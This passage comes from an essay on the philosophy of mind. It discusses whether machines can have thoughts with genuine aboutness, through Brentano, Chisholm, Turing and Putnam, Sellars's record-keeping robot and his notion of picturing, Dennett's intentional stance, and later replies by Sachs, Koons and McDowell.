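# Can a Machine Really Think? Sellars's Robot and Dennett's Intentional Stance

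## What it means to ask whether a machine thinks

Philosophers who ask whether a machine can think usually want to know whether an artificial system could have thoughts of its own. Such thoughts would be inner states that are about things in the world, can be right or wrong about those things, and do not get their meaning entirely from the people who build or use the system. Hardly anyone supposes that a pocket calculator has an opinion about the sums it gets right, as a person doing the same sums does. It is hard to explain this difference, and harder to say whether some machine could have opinions as a person does.

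Two American philosophers gave different answers. Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) took thinking to be an inner counterpart of speech. He held that a word or thought gets its meaning from the part it plays in reasoning, much as a chess piece is a bishop because of how it moves, not because of the wood. In 1960 he imagined a robot that records what it scans and acts on its records, and used it to distinguish two senses of "representing the world". Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) started from the standpoint of someone predicting what a system will do. In 1971 he proposed treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever this predicts its behaviour well, and he left open whether it "really" has them. He later said that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

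### Aboutness

Sellars and Dennett were both dealing with what philosophers call intentionality, which means aboutness. As Dennett and Haugeland (1987) put it in *Intentionality*, a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and it has no special tie to intending to do something. Intentions have intentionality, but so do many other states, such as hopes, fears and memories.

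The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano revived the medieval term "intentional" in 1874. He held that every mental phenomenon has an object (to judge is to affirm or deny something, to desire is to desire something) and that nothing physical has anything similar. If he was right, no purely physical machine could think. His thesis applies equally to brains, and some philosophers have used it to argue that the mind cannot be the brain.

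Aboutness is odd because its object need not exist, as it must for an ordinary physical relation such as sitting next to something. Suppose a Greek sailor believes that Poseidon will calm the sea. There is no Poseidon, yet the belief is about him, and it differs from a child's belief about Santa Claus. Dennett and Haugeland deny that the sailor's belief is really about the idea of Poseidon in his head. An atheist can agree that this idea exists, but the sailor believes something more. And when the object does exist, as when someone believes that London is crowded, the belief is about the city, not an idea of it.

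In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, turned Brentano's thesis into a claim about sentences. He gave three marks of an intentional sentence:

- "Diogenes looked for an honest man" leaves it open whether there are any honest men, and so does its denial. "Diogenes sits in his tub" requires a tub.
- "James believes there are tigers in India" leaves it open whether there are tigers in India, and so does its denial.
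- Swapping two names for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

Chisholm's version of the thesis is that we can describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences, but to describe believing or perceiving we need either those sentences or vocabulary invented for the purpose. One of his examples, "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12", is intentional by his tests, but we lose nothing if we say instead that pressing the two keys produces a slip marked "12". He thought no such replacement was available for the sentence that a man takes something to be a deer.

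Chisholm supported this by showing how a series of proposed replacements failed. Suppose we define Jones's expecting to meet his aunt at the station as a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy and missing her would upset. Jones might meet her but take her for someone else, and the state would not be satisfied. Or he might meet a stranger and take the stranger for his aunt, and it would be. To repair the definition we have to mention what Jones *takes* the person to be, and "takes" is one of the words we were trying to get rid of. Such failures cannot show that no definition will ever work, and Chisholm allowed that simple expectancies in animals or infants might be definable without such words.

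W. V. O. Quine agreed that the vocabulary cannot be reduced, but concluded that theories that rely on it are bankrupt. Dennett and Haugeland answer that theories without it have predicted and explained too little, and that these theories end up using the vocabulary anyway, for instance when a behaviourist defines the stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus.

Chisholm's marks are also only a rough guide. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, points out that "the thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" describes one thing as being about another, yet seems to stay true if any other name for the river is swapped in. Sentences about laws of nature can fail this name-swapping test, even though laws are not directed at anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* notes.

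### Content and the possibility of error

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Its content is what it means, which is more than the thing it represents. In Speaks's example, John may believe that the world's most famous sheep is famous without believing that Dolly the sheep is famous, even though Dolly is that sheep. The name "Zeus" also has a content, although it refers to nobody.

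The condition about error matters most for machines, because many physical things carry information without being able to make a mistake. The mercury in a thermometer, for example, rises with the temperature by natural law. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, hoped to explain aboutness using such cases. On his account, a state carries information about a property if the state would not occur unless the property were present. But a state that occurs without the property then fails to carry the information, and it is hard to see how it could carry the information falsely, as a mistaken belief seems to do.

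Chisholm had run into the same difficulty with language. Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when someone asks "Hund?". If "Hund" applies to whatever Karl is willing to call "Hund", the fox is a Hund and Karl has made no mistake. Counting only what he *usually* calls by the word does not help with rare cases. If the only thing he has ever taken for a unicorn was a horse, his word for unicorns would apply to horses.

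Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, used functions to explain how a state can be about something. A heart is supposed to pump blood, even when it fails to, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. She claims that a state must have a function to be about anything, since only a thing that is supposed to do something can get it wrong. Having a function is not enough, however, because a heart has one and is not about anything. Natural selection can give animals functions without a designer. A machine ordinarily gets its functions from somebody's purposes, so on this approach its maker seems to be part of the explanation of what its states mean.

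The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had noticed something close to this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He distinguished errors of functioning, where a part breaks, from errors of conclusion, where a machine in perfect order types a falsehood such as "0 = 1". He saw no reason why a machine could not make errors of conclusion. But he added that they arise only "when some meaning is attached to the output signals", and did not say who has to attach that meaning.

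### Original and derived intentionality

A road sign that gives the distance to Oxford is about Oxford, and it is wrong if someone has moved it to the wrong road. But the sign has meaning only because people put up signs and read them. A driver who reads it comes to believe that Oxford is ten miles away, and that belief does not seem to need a reader to have meaning. Philosophers say that the sign has derived intentionality and the driver's belief has original intentionality, which Speaks defines as "intentionality not explicable in terms of other intentional phenomena".

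The distinction helps Brentano's defenders answer an obvious objection. Words, maps and fuel gauges are about things but are not mental states, so aboutness alone cannot distinguish the mental from everything else. His defenders can reply that only minds have the original kind of aboutness.

The usual view is that computers have only derived intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia loaded into a computer, so that users can type questions and get answers. On the usual view this machine is a tool, as the printed volumes were, even if a naive user might think there was somebody there. Whatever its states mean is a by-product of how people use it, and the same goes for a chess program that has the goal of beating its owner. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", and they seem to be right. The examples make it plausible that *these*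 machines have only derived intentionality. Extending the conclusion to every artefact requires the further premise that nothing with a maker can come to mean anything its maker or users did not. Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality altogether and held that human meaning is derived too.

### Behaviour, aboutness and consciousness

"Can machines think?" can be a question about how a machine behaves, about whether its states have content, or about whether it has any experience. People often shift between these questions during an argument.

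Turing's paper is mainly about behaviour. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

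Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the imitation game because its thinking was unlike a human's, so losing proves little. Whether winning proves that the machine's words mean anything *to the machine* is more contentious. Turing's best point here is that we already use question and answer to test understanding. An examiner finds out whether a student understands a sonnet or has only memorised it by asking why "a spring day" would not do in place of "a summer's day". People who think that understanding depends on what produces the answers will also want to look inside the machine, while those who think that understanding is just the ability to give such answers will see no reason to.

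Turing discussed consciousness only briefly. He took the objection from a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson, who argued that a machine could not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it felt. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that we need to solve the mystery before answering his question.

Hilary Putnam, in *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?* (1964), considered a harder case, a robot called Oscar that obeys the same psychological laws as a human being but is made of different parts. He examined the arguments for and against Oscar being conscious and found none of them convincing. One argument is that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a gramophone plays music. This fails for a robot that learns, because its programmer built a system that could one day make jokes but did not write the jokes. Another argument is that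 Oscar isn't conscious because someone made him and fixed his behaviour in advance. By that reasoning, if we discovered that superintelligent creators had done the same with us, we would have to conclude, absurdly, that we had never been conscious.

Putnam concluded that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". The decision is whether to accept robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, and he favoured accepting them. But by "conscious" he meant having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so his verdict covers both aboutness and experience. These may need different verdicts, because it could be a fact that some state of Oscar's is about Vienna even if there were no fact about whether he feels anything.

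Sellars kept thoughts and sensations apart because he held that thoughts are about things, while sensations have a felt quality and are not about anything, as Eric Rubenstein explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out their theory that some aboutness is grounded in conscious experience and that all other aboutness derives at least partly from this kind. If they are right, a machine without experience has no thoughts of its own, however good its inner workings. The subject here is aboutness. Behaviour matters as evidence of it, and consciousness matters where somebody argues that thought depends on consciousness.

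### What could give a state its content

Haugeland sorted the available theories into three camps in 1990. In *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, Veit (2022) reviews his classification and raises objections to each camp.

For John Searle and Jerry Fodor, thought depends on having the right inner states. Words and signs get their meaning from minds, and thoughts have theirs because of what goes on inside the mind. Fodor thought that this was the processing of symbols in a "language of thought", which leaves room for machine thought, since computers process symbols too. Searle left it to future science to explain how brains give thoughts their meaning, and Veit reports the complaint that this explains very little. Fodor's view still needs an account of what makes an inner symbol mean horses and not cows. Proposed answers include causal connections and biological functions, and both face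 the problem of how thoughts can be mistaken. On any such view, behaviour alone cannot settle whether a machine thinks, because two machines could behave alike and differ inside.

Sellars, like Robert Brandom and Haugeland, explains content through social practice. On this view, content starts in a public language, whose speakers hold one another to rules about when to say something and what follows from it. A machine would have to take part in this practice, so that others could challenge its statements and it could go wrong by the community's standards. Haugeland admitted that the view excludes animals, robots without a society and human beings who grow up alone. The view may also be circular, because learning a practice seems to require intelligence, and intelligence seems to require thought. Sellars's partial answer was to accept that thoughts cause speech and claim only that we cannot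 explain what a thought *is* except on the model of speech. This removes the circle from the explanation, but it does not explain what an infant has before it joins the practice.

Dennett, following Quine, was an interpretivist. On this view, a system has whatever beliefs a good interpreter would have to attribute to it to make sense of what it does, and there is no further fact for an engineer to find. Haugeland offered a mousetrap as a counterexample. We could say that it wants to kill the mouse, believes that snapping will do it and believes that a mouse is within reach, and we would predict the snap correctly. Dennett was willing to accept cases like this, and wrote that there is "no theoretically motivated threshold" between literal and "as if" belief. A stricter interpretivist can reply that we don't have to attribute beliefs to the mousetrap, because we can predict the snap just as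 well from the spring and the catch. For the same reason, Chisholm didn't have to say that the cash register knows arithmetic. How much this reply helps depends on whether there are systems for which the mechanical description is no longer a real alternative.

Veit defends a more radical option, that nothing has content, including human thought. In that case people have no advantage over machines, though few philosophers have been willing to accept this. The other three views would lead to clearly different conclusions about a robot that lived alone and kept accurate records of its surroundings. Fodor's side would ask how its records work and what connects them to the things recorded. Dennett would check whether attributing beliefs and desires to the robot predicted its movements. If meaning requires a community, the robot could record everything around it correctly and still not mean anything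 by its records.

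## Sellars's robot that records and acts on what it scans

Sellars described a solitary, record-keeping robot in "Being and Being Known", a paper he gave to the American Catholic Philosophical Association in 1960 and reprinted in *Science, Perception and Reality* in 1963. The paper is about the theory of knowledge that Catholic philosophers took from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and Sellars used the robot to show where he thought the theory went wrong. The robot also bears on whether a machine can think, although Sellars was not testing that.

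### The doctrine Sellars was criticising

Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, explain knowledge through the forms of things. A triangular block has the form of triangularity. When somebody thinks about triangles, the same form is present in the intellect, where Thomists call it a "mental word". The intellect doesn't become triangular, so the form must be present in a different way, which they call the immaterial mode. The intellect abstracts the form from the senses, which also take on forms immaterially. According to *A Summary Of "Being And Being Known" by Wilfred Sellars* (2023), a blog post that follows the paper point by point, Sellars thought this account worth examining because Thomists rely on it to argue that the intellect is immaterial.

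Sellars thought the Thomist doctrine was half right. Descartes and the early twentieth-century realists had held that thinking of a triangle and thinking of a square differ only in what they are related to. Sellars objected that the two acts must also differ in themselves, in ways that correspond to the differences between their objects. He thought the Thomists had seen this but were wrong to explain the correspondence by saying that the same form exists in both the thing and the mind.

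Sellars started with sensation. A Thomist would say that a red apple and the sensation of it have the same form in different modes. Sellars replied that they have different forms, and that we use the word "red" for them in two senses. The apple is red in the ordinary sense, while the sensation is "red" in the derivative sense that it is the kind of sensation red things cause. The two need not share anything, but sensations resemble and differ from one another in ways that match the resemblances and differences among their causes. Sellars called this match an isomorphism, a mathematical term for a pairing of two groups of items in which relations within one group correspond to relations within the other. If he was right, the intellect cannot get forms from the senses. He added that abstraction had trouble explaining logical words anyway, since it is hard to see what one could look at to abstract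 "not" or "or".

Sellars then argued that a similar match holds between thoughts and the world, and that thoughts could not be about the world without it. He called this match picturing and distinguished it from the aboutness itself, which he called signifying. In a passage quoted in Carl Sachs's *In Defense of Picturing*, Sellars wrote that "a confusion between signifying and picturing is the root" of the Thomist idea that the intellect takes on the natures of things immaterially.

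Scholars dispute whether Aquinas held the doctrine in this form. In *The Identity of Knower and Known*, O'Callaghan (2014) argues that Sellars relied too heavily on the philosopher Peter Geach's account of the "mental word". Even if Sellars misread Aquinas, the robot example would still separate picturing from signifying.

### How the robot works

Sellars asks us to imagine an "anthropoid robot of the future". It emits high-frequency radiation and receives what bounces back, much as a radar set does. The returning signal carries information about the structure of the robot's surroundings and its own body, and the robot prints this information on a tape. Sellars calls the printed records "sentences" and "observations", putting both words in inverted commas.

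The robot also adds entries for things it has not observed. It derives some through logical and mathematical moves on existing entries, and others through induction. In Sellars's example, the tape contains several pairs of entries in which lightning is followed by thunder a little later and a little way off, and no pair in which lightning is followed by "peace". The robot then prints a general "sentence" to the effect that thunder follows whenever there is lightning. Sellars adds that the wiring must cancel this generalisation if a later pair of observations conflicts with it.

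Finally, the robot is wired to act. It prints general resolutions of the form "Whenever I am in circumstances C, I shall do A". When its tape shows that it is in C, the robot prints "I shall now do A", and Sellars stipulates that it is built to do A next. He calls this a "practical syllogism", an old name for reasoning from a general aim and a particular circumstance to an action.

As the robot wanders about, its tape comes to hold what Sellars calls an "increasingly adequate and detailed picture of its environment", and its behaviour fits its surroundings better and better. He grants that we would naturally say it finds out more and more about the world "if we permitted ourselves to talk about it in human terms", but at this stage he has not claimed that we are entitled to talk that way.

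### Three things, three entries, one walk to a shed

The lightning and thunder give the robot little reason to go anywhere. The following invented example keeps to Sellars's design but replaces the thunder with rain, so that the robot has something to get away from.

The robot is standing in a field. A boulder is 20 metres to its east, and a shed is directly behind the boulder, 50 metres from the robot. At noon lightning flashes 3 kilometres to the west. The robot's code uses the letters K, M, Z and R. On earlier days it recorded several cases of Z followed ten minutes later by R, and it has printed the corresponding generalisation. It also has a wired-in resolution to go to the nearest M whenever R is due.

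| Step | What the robot prints or does | How we would translate it |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | K 20 E | There is a boulder 20 metres to the east. |
| Second entry | M 50 E | There is a shed 50 metres to the east. |
| Third entry | Z 3000 W 12:00 | There was lightning 3 kilometres to the west at noon. |
| Inference | R 0 12:10 | It will rain here at ten past twelve. |
| Action | Prints GO M 50 E; the motors start, and the robot curves round the boulder and stops inside the shed | "I shall now go to the shed", and it goes there. |

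An engineer could explain everything in the middle column without the translations. An echo from an object 50 metres away comes back after about a third of a microsecond, and a circuit turns that delay into the figure 50. If the shed had been 60 metres away, the robot would have printed 60. The figure after K is smaller than the figure after M because the boulder is nearer than the shed. The steering circuit uses both figures, so the robot swings wide at 20 metres and halts at 50. The engineer has to mention sheds, marks, motors and what causes what, but not what any mark means.

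The robot's entries picture its surroundings because the way they differ from and depend on one another corresponds to the way the boulder, the shed and the lightning are laid out in space and time. K does not look like a boulder, and a resemblance would not help. Sellars later described picturing as a relation "between two relational systems". Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars’s Practical Philosophy*, repeat his example of a road map. The size of the circle for Urbana, Illinois, shows the town's population, and the circle's position relative to Chicago's shows the town's distance and direction from Chicago. They add that a picture of this kind must cover time as well as space, because everything an agent does takes time. The robot's entry about rain, for example, is useful only because it puts the rain ten minutes ahead.

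Sellars compared the robot's tape, as "a distant analogy", to a gramophone record. The wavy groove pictures the music that it can reproduce, but we cannot separate this picturing from the procedures for making and playing records. Someone who had never come across a record player could measure the groove precisely and still have no reason to connect it with music. In the same way, Sellars says, the patterns on the tape picture things through the robot's "physical habitus", and not "merely by virtue of being patterns on the tape". He means the robot's standing mechanical and electronic propensities to add to the tape, scan it and respond to it.

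Ludwig Wittgenstein had already used a gramophone record in his *Tractatus* to illustrate how language depicts the world, as Sachs points out in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*. Sellars took the idea of a picture from the *Tractatus*, along with the phrase "method of projection", Wittgenstein's name for what connects a picture with what it depicts. For Sellars, the method of projection involves machinery and what it does.

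The analogy is inexact in two important ways. Sachs notes that a vinyl record keeps nearly all the structure of the sound, whereas animal senses probably work more like a compressed music file, which discards much of it. The robot also discards detail, since it prints M for both a red shed and a green one, so the match between its entries and the world is looser than a strict isomorphism, in which nothing is lost. And unlike a record, which is made to play the music back, the entry M 50 E is there to get the robot to the shed.

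### What it takes for an entry to mean something

Sellars thought that saying "M" means *shed* in the robot's code is like translating a German word. When we tell an English speaker that "grün" means *green*, we compare it with an English word that does for English speakers what "grün" does for Germans. In the same way, the statement about "M" classifies it with our word "shed" by comparing what "M" does on the robot's tape with what "shed" does in English. Sellars denied that the statement is about a connection between a mark and a kind of building, although it sounds like one.

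The translator relies on the same facts as the engineer. The robot prints M when it scans sheds, draws conclusions from M entries, and acts on them by going indoors. But the translator also classifies M with a word of ours, which the engineer did not need to do, and this brings M under the standards that we apply to words. The entry M 50 E is now either true or false, and the entry about rain either follows from the evidence or doesn't. Sellars traced those standards to the rules of a linguistic community.

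The difference is visible when something goes wrong. Suppose the farmer took down the shed after the robot's last scan. The engineer will report that the tape and the field no longer correspond, and predict that the robot will stop on an empty patch of grass and get wet. The translator will say that the robot's record is false. Both are describing the same mishap, and each description is complete in its own terms.

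A translation of this kind can be better or worse. An English speaker who hears that there is a shed in the field can conclude that somebody built it and that it may contain tools. The robot draws no such conclusions from M, so perhaps "shelter" or "hollow thing big enough to stand in" would be a better translation. In Sachs's version, we ascribe meaning to the robot's states to the extent that we can write a translation manual for them. This seems a fair reading of Sellars, and it makes whether the robot's entries mean anything partly a matter of degree.

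Sachs adds that to write the manual, we would have to notice what the robot is responding to in our shared surroundings, sort its states by their role in its behaviour, and then compare them with our own concepts. He calls this triangulation, a term he takes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, because it involves the robot, the translator and the world. He also says that the purpose of ascribing meaning is to help systems with different inner workings cooperate. The comparison of roles comes from Sellars, but the triangle and the emphasis on cooperation are Sachs's. On his theory, a person is a system that can do this with others who can do it too, and that can think "I am one of you". Nothing the robot in the field has done so far qualifies it as a person, because it has not tried to translate us as we can translate its tape.

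### What follows for machine thought

Near the end of the paper, Sellars says that the intellect, considered as part of the natural world, is the central nervous system. He adds that "recent cybernetic theory", the new science of control and communication in animals and machines, helps explain how patterns in the brain picture the world. So the robot was mainly a model of us. It allowed him to describe a thinking animal as an engineer might, without the vocabulary of thought, and to suggest that what we know from the inside as thoughts may be states of the brain.

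If that is right, one argument against thinking machines is weaker. The Thomist held that the mind's match with the world requires something immaterial. But the robot, which is made of wires and tape, also matches the world in detail, and this match improves with experience and guides what the robot does. A Thomist could answer that this is the wrong kind of match and that understanding still requires an immaterial intellect. He would then have to explain what signifying involves that comparing the roles of words leaves out, and he could no longer appeal to the mere fact that mind and world correspond.

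None of this settles whether the robot thinks. Sellars held that picturing is necessary for signifying, but he did not say that it was sufficient. The inverted commas round "observations" show that he was leaving the question unanswered.

In *In Defense of Picturing*, Sachs writes that Sellars's robot displays "genuinely intelligent behavior without anything that seems to resemble intentionality", but in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons* he allows that its states have meaning so far as we can translate them. These remarks are consistent if the first describes what an engineer finds and the second what a translator is entitled to say. But then we have to choose one of these two vocabularies before we can ask whether the robot has intentionality, and anyone who wanted a yes or no may feel that Sellars has changed the subject. Dennett's proposal to attribute beliefs wherever this predicts behaviour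 provokes a similar complaint, though he judged the attribution by its predictions and Sellars by comparing roles.

### Whether the match comes too cheaply

Some argue that everything pictures everything else, which would make picturing of little interest. Koons and Sachs present the argument using two columns of items, the As and the Bs, with no causal connection between them. One column can be mapped onto the other in indefinitely many ways. Pairing the first A with the first B may look natural, but only because of how we have written them down.

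There are six ways to pair the robot's three entries with the three things in the field, and 3,628,800 ways to pair ten entries with ten things. The relations between the entries don't rule out most of these pairings if we are free to choose how to read the relations. For example, we can pair K with the shed and M with the boulder, and the entries will still mirror the layout of the field if we take a larger number to mean a nearer object. With enough ingenuity in choosing how to read the relations, we could even treat a handful of pebbles on a beach as a map of Chicago.

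Sellars's answer is in his remark about the robot's habitus. The robot already uses the tape in one way, so we are not free to choose how to read it. The echo from the shed produced the M entry. If the farmer moves the shed, the next scan will change the figure after M and leave the figure after K alone. The robot uses the figure after M to stop its motors at the shed. On the perverse pairing, a larger number means a nearer object, but the robot would have to travel further to reach it. Koons and Sachs conclude that the match exists only in the actual behaviour of a system that correlates the two sets of items.

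This solves the problem of the pebbles but leaves a smaller one, because the scanning process has many stages. The shed causes the M entry, but so do the near wall of the shed, the returning echo and the pulse in the receiver, and the entry normally varies with all of them. The robot's use of the entry narrows down what the entry pictures, since the robot drives to the shed and not to the echo. But it also drives to the near wall on its way in. Together, scanning and conduct seem to link an entry to a region of the world, which may be all an engineer needs, without determining exactly which item in that region the entry pictures.

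A representation also needs more than a reliable causal connection to what it represents. Iron responds to water by rusting, but nobody thinks the rust represents the water. Koons and Sachs say that representational states must also lead to one another and to action. They cite a late essay, "Mental Events", in which Sellars requires a representing organism to have dispositions by which it makes maps of its surroundings that include itself and its own behaviour. The robot of 1960 already comes close to this, because its scan takes in its own body.

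### What makes a picture correct

In *Naturalism and Ontology* (1979), Sellars raised an objection to his own view that picturing is a relation in nature. A picture can be incorrect, but an ordinary natural relation, such as a shed's being east of a boulder, simply holds or doesn't. Sellars admitted that to call a picture correct is to apply a standard. But people who accept a standard also come to behave in regular ways, and these regularities are facts like any others. A teacher who rewards a child for saying "red" when something red is present, and corrects her otherwise, is following a rule. The result is a connection between red things and a sound that a scientist could record, and picturing consists of such connections.

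Koons and Sachs understand why this answer has disappointed people. Sellars elsewhere explained the correctness of a simple factual statement by the correctness of the picture. If a correct picture is in turn one that conforms to the rules of the language, it is hard to see how picturing could connect the language to anything outside it. They concede that we cannot step outside our concepts to compare the picture with the world. Jay Rosenberg, who defended picturing in the 1970s, gave it up and then came back to it, conceded this too. He wrote that we need only find out whether a is red to find out whether "a is red" is a correct picture.

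Koons and Sachs reply that incorrect pictures have consequences whether or not anybody can inspect them from outside. They imagine Isabella, whose map of Illinois puts Chicago south of Urbana. She heads south and does not find Chicago. The mismatch between her map and the world explains why her plans fail, and because they fail, she is under pressure to revise the map.

The robot that stopped where the shed used to be is in a similar position, with two differences. It will revise its tape only if someone has wired it to, as Sellars said the engineer must do for failed generalisations. And getting wet is a failure only because the engineer also wired in a resolution to avoid rain, whereas Isabella had her own reasons for wanting to get to Chicago. So the reply explains rather well how a system's errors are corrected, but it is less convincing about what makes them errors, at least for a machine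 whose purposes somebody else has chosen.

Sachs makes this process of correction the core of picturing. He draws on Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener described feedback as using the difference between the motion we want and the motion we get as a new input to reduce that difference. Sachs has some evidence for connecting Sellars with cybernetics. Sellars owned Wiener's 1948 book, he mentions cybernetics at the end of the paper, and his talk of computing machines and guided missiles fits the field's literature. The robot does cancel generalisations that fail, and its actions change what it will scan next.

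Still, the definition of picturing by feedback is Sachs's. Sellars states a broader requirement, that the patterns be added to, scanned and responded to in the right way. Sellars's gramophone record meets something like this requirement but not Sachs's, because playing a record does not correct the groove. Sachs says that feedback in the making and use of records lets the groove picture the music, but this seems to read too much into the example. Sachs's version may well be the better theory, though, because it would explain why a tape that gets corrected is a better candidate for representing the world than a groove that does not.

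### McDowell's objection and the replies to it

Even philosophers close to Sellars have doubted that he needed picturing. Sachs (2018) recounts in *‘We pragmatists mourn Sellars as a Lost Leader’* that Richard Rorty, after twenty years as a committed follower, began to distance himself in 1979 with a criticism of Rosenberg. John McDowell raises a more specific objection in his essay "Sellars's Thomism". In O’Callaghan's summary, McDowell finds in Sellars a "blind spot" about truth as a standard, and he argues that aboutness belongs in the real world after all, in the form of truth.

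The entry M 50 E on the tape illustrates the objection. Sellars offers two kinds of statement about it. One describes its causes and effects, and the other compares M with an English word. But we can also say that the entry is true only if there is a shed 50 metres to the east. This statement relates the entry to a shed, not to the word "shed", by specifying what would make the entry *correct*, which no list of causes and effects does. If such statements are legitimate, then meaning already connects the mind with the world, and Sellars didn't need a second relation that doesn't involve meaning to connect them.

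Sachs replies that no amount of reflection on meaning can give us what he calls cognitive friction, the assurance that the world constrains what we think. Logic can't provide it, because a contradiction shows only that two beliefs can't both be true and leaves open which of them the world bears out. The image of friction comes from McDowell, who worried in *Mind and World* about thought "spinning in a void". Koons and Sachs say that a thought about the observable world must have a place in a network of inferences, which gives it content. It must also vary systematically with the state of the surroundings, which gives it *empirical* content. Picturing meets this second condition.

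This is a good case for having a causal account of how thoughts track things, but a weaker one against McDowell, who can accept such an account and still deny that it can replace an account of truth. In the example of the missing shed, picturing explains why the robot is standing in the rain. To say that its entry was *false*, and not merely that the tape no longer matched the field, we need to translate the entry and state what would make it true. Since the robot is in perfect working order, its error is what Turing called an error of conclusion rather than an error of functioning.

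McDowell and Sachs disagree partly over the word "intentionality." McDowell took Sellars to deny that intentionality is a relation between mind and world. Sachs answers that Sellars kept the relation but left it to science to describe, as picturing. Yet Koons and Sachs begin their own account of Sellars by stating that intentionality or meaning is *not* a relation between mind and world. The two statements can be reconciled if "intentionality" includes picturing in Sachs's reply to McDowell but covers only signifying in the account with Koons. On either usage, Sellars held that words such as "means" do not name a connection between a mark and a thing, and McDowell disputes this.

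### From record to action

Sellars also has to explain how a picture could guide conduct. He said in *Naturalism and Ontology* that maps have no words for actions. We can read from a map that Chicago is north of Urbana, but not that we should drive north. If the robot's picture is also purely descriptive, the robot needs something more to move from description to action. In 1960 Sellars used the wired-in resolutions for this, so that the robot reasons from a general rule and a description of its circumstances.

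Koons and Sachs think the rule is unnecessary, for a reason that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose nobody may infer "Fido is a mammal" from "Fido is a dog" without the extra premise that if Fido is a dog, he is a mammal. By the same demand, we need a third premise to say that the conclusion follows from those two, and so on forever. At some point a thinker has to move from one thought to the next without such a premise. Sellars accepted this for reasoning about facts but still treated practical reasoning as if it always needed a stated principle. Koons and Sachs extend his argument to action and call the result material practical inference, as when an animal registers a predator within range and runs without needing a principle that tells it to.

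This is an addition to Sellars's account, though his robot already depends on something like it. Once the robot has printed "I shall now do A", it does A, and the tape contains no further instruction to act on what it has printed. If that last step needs no rule, an engineer could presumably remove the printed resolution about rain and wire the R entries straight to the motors, and the robot would still end up in the shed.

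The change affects how we should interpret the robot's states. Koons and Sachs give the example of an animal looking at a lion. The animal's inner state represents a brown lion crouching in tall grass if we consider only how the state matches the scene, but a *dangerous* lion if we also consider that it makes the animal run away. By the same reasoning, "shelter" is a better translation of M than "shed", because the robot uses a shed only to get out of the rain.

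Koons and Sachs do not conclude that such an animal follows rules as people do. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly gets a foul taste and may avoid monarchs afterwards, but it has not broken a rule, and other birds will not reproach it. Similarly, the robot in the field gets correction only from the rain.

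## A parrot and a child who both say "red"

When a child calls a lemon red, her father says "No, yellow", and if she persists he may hold the lemon up against a tomato. He is correcting her by a standard for using the word, and he expects her to adopt it and one day use it to correct other people. Sellars thought that distinctively human thinking depends on this kind of training.

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who developed Sellars's ideas, illustrates the point with a parrot. Suppose somebody trains a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and it does as well on a set of coloured cards as a child of three. The child has told us what colour the card is, but most of us would say the parrot has not told us anything. Eyesight and accuracy can't explain the difference, since the parrot may beat the child at both. Brandom's explanation is that the child can do more with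 the word than the parrot, which draws no conclusions from its squawk. The child can conclude that the card is coloured, will refuse to call it green, and can answer, if asked how she knows, that she is looking at it.

### Three kinds of move

Sellars's *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974) lists three kinds of behaviour that every language needs. "Language entry transitions" lead from the world to words, as when a girl sees a traffic light and says "The light is red". "Intra-linguistic moves" lead from words to other words, as when she adds "So we have to wait". "Language departure transitions" lead from words to action, as when she says "I'll stop here" and stops.

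The child doesn't have to speak aloud to think that the light is red. In this paper Sellars treated thinking so as candidly saying so, or being about to. He called this position Verbal Behaviorism and admitted that it was "radically oversimplified", but he wanted to see how much of meaning he could explain before bringing in inner thoughts.

The parrot makes only the first kind of move. Sellars accepted that a speaker must know what "red" means, but he took this knowledge to be a kind of know-how, not something silent that accompanies the words. Unlike a parrot, a speaker with this know-how makes utterances that "cohere with each other and with the context in which they occur".

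Much of this coherence lies in what speakers avoid saying. Sellars imagined reporting that Tom said "It is not raining", as opposed to merely making those noises. The report would be absurd if Tom were also disposed to utter, in earnest and when the weather mattered, "It is raining and it is not raining". A parrot that has been given nuts for "red" in one drill and for "green" in another might well say both when shown the same card.

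Some real parrots have done better than this one. Alex, a grey parrot that the American psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for some thirty years, could look at two objects and say whether they matched in colour or in shape. It is hard to tell whether Alex was moving from word to word, and on Sellars's account there need not be a sharp answer. He thought that children begin with noises that sound like words, which we call words only "by courtesy and anticipation". He also thought that they learn all the parts of language together, tentatively at first, rather than learning names for things first and logic later.

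### Two kinds of rule

If speaking a language means obeying rules, it seems impossible for a beginner to learn one, because she would have to understand the rules before she could obey them, and she would need a language to understand them. Akagi (2009) explains in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* that Sellars avoided this regress by distinguishing two kinds of rule.

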